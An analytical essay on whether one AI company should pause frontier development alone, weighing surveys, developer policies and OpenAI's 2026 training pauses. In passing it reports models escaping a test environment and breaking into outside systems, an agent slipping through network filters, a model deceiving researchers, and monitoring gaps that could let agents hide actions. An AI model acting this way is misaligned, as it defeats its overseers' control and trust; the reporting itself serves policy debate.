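Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. Their median was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Models trained on much the same writing will tend to agree, so these answers are far from 241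 independent opinions.

Estimates also depend on how "doom" is defined. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction and others include lesser disasters, and that no scientific method can determine the odds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 62 per cent from experts and 70 per cent from superforecasters for a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such a disaster is much smaller than extinction, so these forecasts are little help in estimating the probability of extinction.

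None of these numbers is exactly c, because a respondent who expects governments to slow AI down will give a lower figure than the risk if nobody pauses. Gan similarly uses a forecast of a 25 per cent chance of takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 as a cautious low estimate, because his model assumes development at full speed.

A more serious problem is that the surveys don't cover a, b or f. The first illustration depends on a one-point gap between b and c, and widening it to two points raises the break-even chance from 20 to 33 per cent. People who disagree about c by 50 points or more are unlikely to settle whether the gap is one point or two by comparing their overall estimates.

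### Unilateral disarmament as a comparison

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* explicitly uses the nuclear comparison to argue against a pause. It argues that no sane leader would give up advanced tools for cyber defence when hackers have already used AI to attack Taiwanese government websites. It concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work", especially for a country already under attack.

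The argument is stronger than its Cold War equivalent in one respect. Cyberattacks happen all the time, whereas nuclear attack was only a possibility, so a country that gave up its cyber defences would suffer at once. However, the argument is about a country. When one company pauses, the country's other companies keep working, and the paused company's customers keep the defensive tools they already have. The loss would come later and be smaller, unless the company was so far ahead that no other could replace it.

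Many supporters of a pause also reject a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a supporter who keeps proposing an enforceable agreement between America and China, and an opponent who keeps replying that America can't pause alone. The supporter agrees that it can't. Hardin similarly objected that Lackey had left out mutual disarmament.

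The Cold War also offers a precedent for a mutual pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But it warns that a company pausing alone might fall far behind its rivals without making anyone safer. This is the case where b equals c, with the added disadvantage of falling behind. The first table gives a break-even chance of 25 per cent for that case, so pausing alone is futile only if the chance that anyone will follow is also low.

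Supporters of a unilateral pause dispute that. A LessWrong post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, proposes that Anthropic stop for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders check. The post predicts enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, partly because the heads of both have said they would stop if others did. It describes Meta, xAI and Chinese developers as less likely to follow, but argues that they could not catch up much in three months.

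Some commenters reply that a unilateral pause can be tried only once, and that it would make a worldwide pause less likely. They say Anthropic could instead continue, build up its influence with governments and other companies, and pause later, when more researchers shared its worries. This is the AI version of keeping one's weapons while negotiating, and it changes c. If continuing has a 15 per cent chance of leading to a joint pause, the risk under that policy is 9.4 per cent instead of 10, and the break-even chance for pausing now rises from 20 to 32 per cent. The argument is good if the company does use its influence in this way, but a company could also repeat it every year until it was too late.

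In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited plan. He is replying to another post by Alexander, "Against SURA", which he thinks attacks too crude a version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments, and defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams. It moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

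This closely resembles McMahan's suggestion that the United States try minimum deterrence first and see how Moscow reacted. Its advantage is that it keeps b close to c. If a short pause without followers raises the risk only from 10 to 10.2 per cent, the break-even chance falls to about 5 per cent. The drawback is that rivals who know the pause will end soon can wait it out, so the plan may reduce f itself as well as the f needed to break even.

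### Choosing when nobody knows whether rivals will follow

Nobody has a reliable figure for f, and decision rules that don't use probabilities give different results here than in the nuclear case. Maximin, at least in its simplest form, favoured disarming, but it favours neither pausing nor continuing. An AI catastrophe is still possible if one company pauses alone, so the worst outcome is the same either way. Maximin would favour a ban that every developer obeyed.

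Opponents of pausing alone tend to assume that rivals will not follow, so they compare only b with c. This is also a worst-case rule, applied to the rivals' response. In the first illustration, it avoids the one-point loss but ignores the possible four-point gain. Under Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, the company should also continue if pausing would raise the chance of a dangerous rival taking the lead by more than it would lower the chance of catastrophe.

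Supporters often rely on something close to a dominance argument. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that if advanced AI can work out how to make AI safe, whoever leads will use it to do so, since no developer wants to lose control. If the problem is very hard, whoever leads will fail. It doesn't matter who is ahead in either case, so a company loses nothing important by pausing and might start something larger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar view in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think developers have almost no chance of success, so it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" win.

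The dominance argument leaves out the cases in between, where the problem is hard but a careful company could solve it and a careless one would not. Even a modest chance of such a case can change the answer. If that chance is 20 per cent, and losing the careful leader would then raise the risk by ten points, b is two points higher than c and the break-even chance is 33 per cent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can dismiss such cases, but someone who puts the overall risk at 10 per cent probably can't, because they must think developers have a good chance of succeeding.

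A pause that ends if nobody follows depends less on guessing f in advance, because the company learns something about f from how rivals react. Irving argues that getting a company to promise a conditional pause is not always easier than getting it to pause outright, because the promise commits it to acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty. A rival might announce a pause and train in secret, or slow down for reasons of its own, and the company would have to judge which had happened before deciding whether to resume.

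## What AI developers have said and done about stopping alone

The leading AI developers have published policies on when they would hold back a model, and in 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice. For a developer deciding whether to pause alone, these policies and pauses give some evidence about how likely rivals are to follow and how much it would lose by stopping.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

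Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any existing safeguards. But some safeguards it had planned for more capable models, including a demanding standard of protection against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry.

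Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

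In the break-even formula, this reasoning assumes that f, the chance that rivals follow, is low. It also assumes that b, the risk if they don't, is higher than c, the risk if nobody pauses. Anthropic gives no figure for any of these. It says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic may be right that b is higher than c, but pausing could still lower the risk if f were high enough.

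Anthropic's experience suggests that rivals do follow some steps. In its post on the revision, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Some companies also introduced similar filters to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. These steps required fairly little sacrifice, though. Anthropic introduced its version of these safeguards alone in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. Rivals may still refuse to copy a precaution that requires a much larger sacrifice.

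The post gives two further reasons why pausing alone would be difficult. First, the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies did not establish that it was high. A company that cannot demonstrate a danger will find it harder to persuade rivals to stop. Second, one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", so a company that promised to pause until it had such security might never resume.

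The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the revision as a broken promise. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If he is right, the revision lowered f, since rivals are less likely to join a pause if they expect the others to abandon it. Anthropic's defence is that it changed the policy openly, before its models reached the higher levels. That is better than breaking the promise later, but the revision still shows that a written promise to stop alone is weak evidence that a company will stop.

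The revised policy contains some narrower promises about competitors. The promises that involve delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
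| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor lacks strong precautions | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

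The dispute over pausing alone is mostly about the last row. Anthropic promises to stop when it is well ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by stopping. It also promises to stop when everyone else is already careful, but a single careless competitor releases it from that promise.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, it said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

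This clause applies only after a rival has released a system, so OpenAI doesn't need to predict its rivals' behaviour to use it. It depends on the assumption that OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for misuse, because OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to help a terrorist who can get the same help from a rival's model. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system could cause a disaster of its own.

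Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and names Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. If several developers adopt similar clauses, a single careless release could let all of them relax, and each company that did so might give the others a further excuse. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

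OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter in another respect, because it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. This requirement became relevant in the summer of 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had slowed down, pausing reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

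The delay was longer than "two weeks" for some of OpenAI's work. Its largest planned training run and much other work on Astra were still on hold when it made the announcement. But smaller training runs continued, so the company never stopped altogether.

Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier, it had published a 186-page report arguing that, with its safeguards in place, it did not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. SmarterX, a trade blog, suggests that other labs were probably slowing down quietly, but rivals can't respond to a slowdown they don't know about.

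OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

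Sales do not seem to have suffered. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September, used so much computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with more customers than it can serve loses research time when it pauses training, but little immediate revenue.

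The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

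OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the pause had some benefit outside OpenAI. Neither that article nor Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) mentions a rival pausing in response or gives a figure for lost revenue.

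On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers.

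OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This probably didn't cost the company much, because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, in September. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a little longer for an improvement. Neither Beaumont nor Gangwar reports that a rival held back a model in return.

### Why short pauses are weak evidence about a long one

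OpenAI paused mainly to repair faults in its own systems, including its network filter, so its rivals had little reason to join in. They would have a better reason to stop if the pause were a response to a danger that every developer shared. Such a pause would also last long enough for their governments and employees to put pressure on them. But they would gain much more by carrying on, so it is hard to say whether f would be higher or lower.

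The absence of followers should therefore lower estimates of f only slightly. Suppose someone initially thinks rivals are 30 per cent likely to join a long pause. Suppose also that rivals have a 10 per cent chance of copying a two-week pause if they would join a long one, and a 2 per cent chance if they wouldn't. If nobody copies the two-week pause, the estimate falls only to about 28 per cent.

The cost of a short pause is also a poor guide to the cost of a long one. A company can keep selling its existing models during a two-week pause, but over a year its rivals would probably release several better ones and many customers would switch. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for stock market listings, which would make a long fall in growth especially expensive. A short pause may even help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios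 that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

A pause for repairs also has a fairly clear end, because OpenAI could test whether it had closed the gap in its filters. No comparable test exists for whether AI in general has become safe enough to continue. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

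Even a developer's repairs to its own systems can be hard to check. Reuters reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

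OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This rule could lead to longer pauses, because a company that applied it strictly could not resume until it showed that continuing was safe, which might take months. But OpenAI admits that making these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, so a company in a hurry might accept a weak one.

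The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two, restart and still be among the leaders. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. That claim now looks too strong for short pauses, though it may be right for long ones. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

### How long a lead lasts

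A company that stops alone can pause for roughly the length of its lead before a rival catches up. SmarterX expects open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to take 6 to 12 months to match the power of OpenAI's latest models. This estimate is rough and comes from a weak source. It also measures the lead over open-source models, and a company's lead over its closest competitor is probably shorter. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, which suggests that neither company was far ahead.

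OpenAI's release schedule gives some idea of how far a developer could fall behind during a pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned a major improvement for October. A close rival moving at that speed could release two or three new versions during the three-month pause that the LessWrong post proposed for Anthropic. A developer with a lead of 6 to 12 months would lose only a quarter to a half of it in the same pause.

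The lead that matters for safety may be longer than the one that matters commercially. Suppose that a company's closest rival is one month behind and equally careful, and that the nearest careless developer is nine months behind. If the company paused for six months, it would lose first place and many of its customers, but no careless developer would take the lead, so b might be barely higher than c. A company that says it can't pause because of competition should say which competitor it means.

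Even on this more generous measure, a lead of 6 to 12 months allows only the shorter waits in the range that Bostrom's models recommend, from some months to a few years. Companies also can't measure their leads precisely, because their rivals have unreleased models. This weakens Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead, because the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

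### From one company's pause to a joint one

Developers have been much more willing to support slowing down together. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement seems to be "Pacing the Frontier", which SmarterX says more than 1,300 lab employees signed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

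This is good evidence that the companies would like a joint slowdown, but weaker evidence that they would follow a company that stopped first. An executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still see a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead. But McMahan hoped that the Soviet Union would reciprocate partly to avoid looking militaristic, and executives who have publicly called for a slowdown might be similarly embarrassed to ignore a rival's pause.

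Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would require. They say this makes subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the July statement and the quick replies to Amodei.

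The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. On their reading of the law, a company may therefore pause alone and a government may make everyone pause, but the companies may not agree among themselves to pause.

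Even if the suit fails, it could make rivals less likely to follow a unilateral pause. A company that announced its own pause within hours of a competitor's might expect the same accusation. Waiting and giving separate reasons would be safer, but the company that paused first might resume in the meantime. An open offer to stop if others do is riskier still, because it invites the kind of agreement the plaintiffs object to.

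Amodei had already written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the labs, or at least enabled them, and had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. That is true of work a company can do alone, such as OpenAI's repairs, but a waiver would matter much more for an agreement between labs on how fast to develop new models.

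A law that applied to every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, and unlike a voluntary promise, it could be enforced. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company can meet the challenge alone. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, though these would not necessarily include a pause.

President Trump was less receptive. In late September he agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. A large lead would also let the United States slow down for a while without being overtaken.
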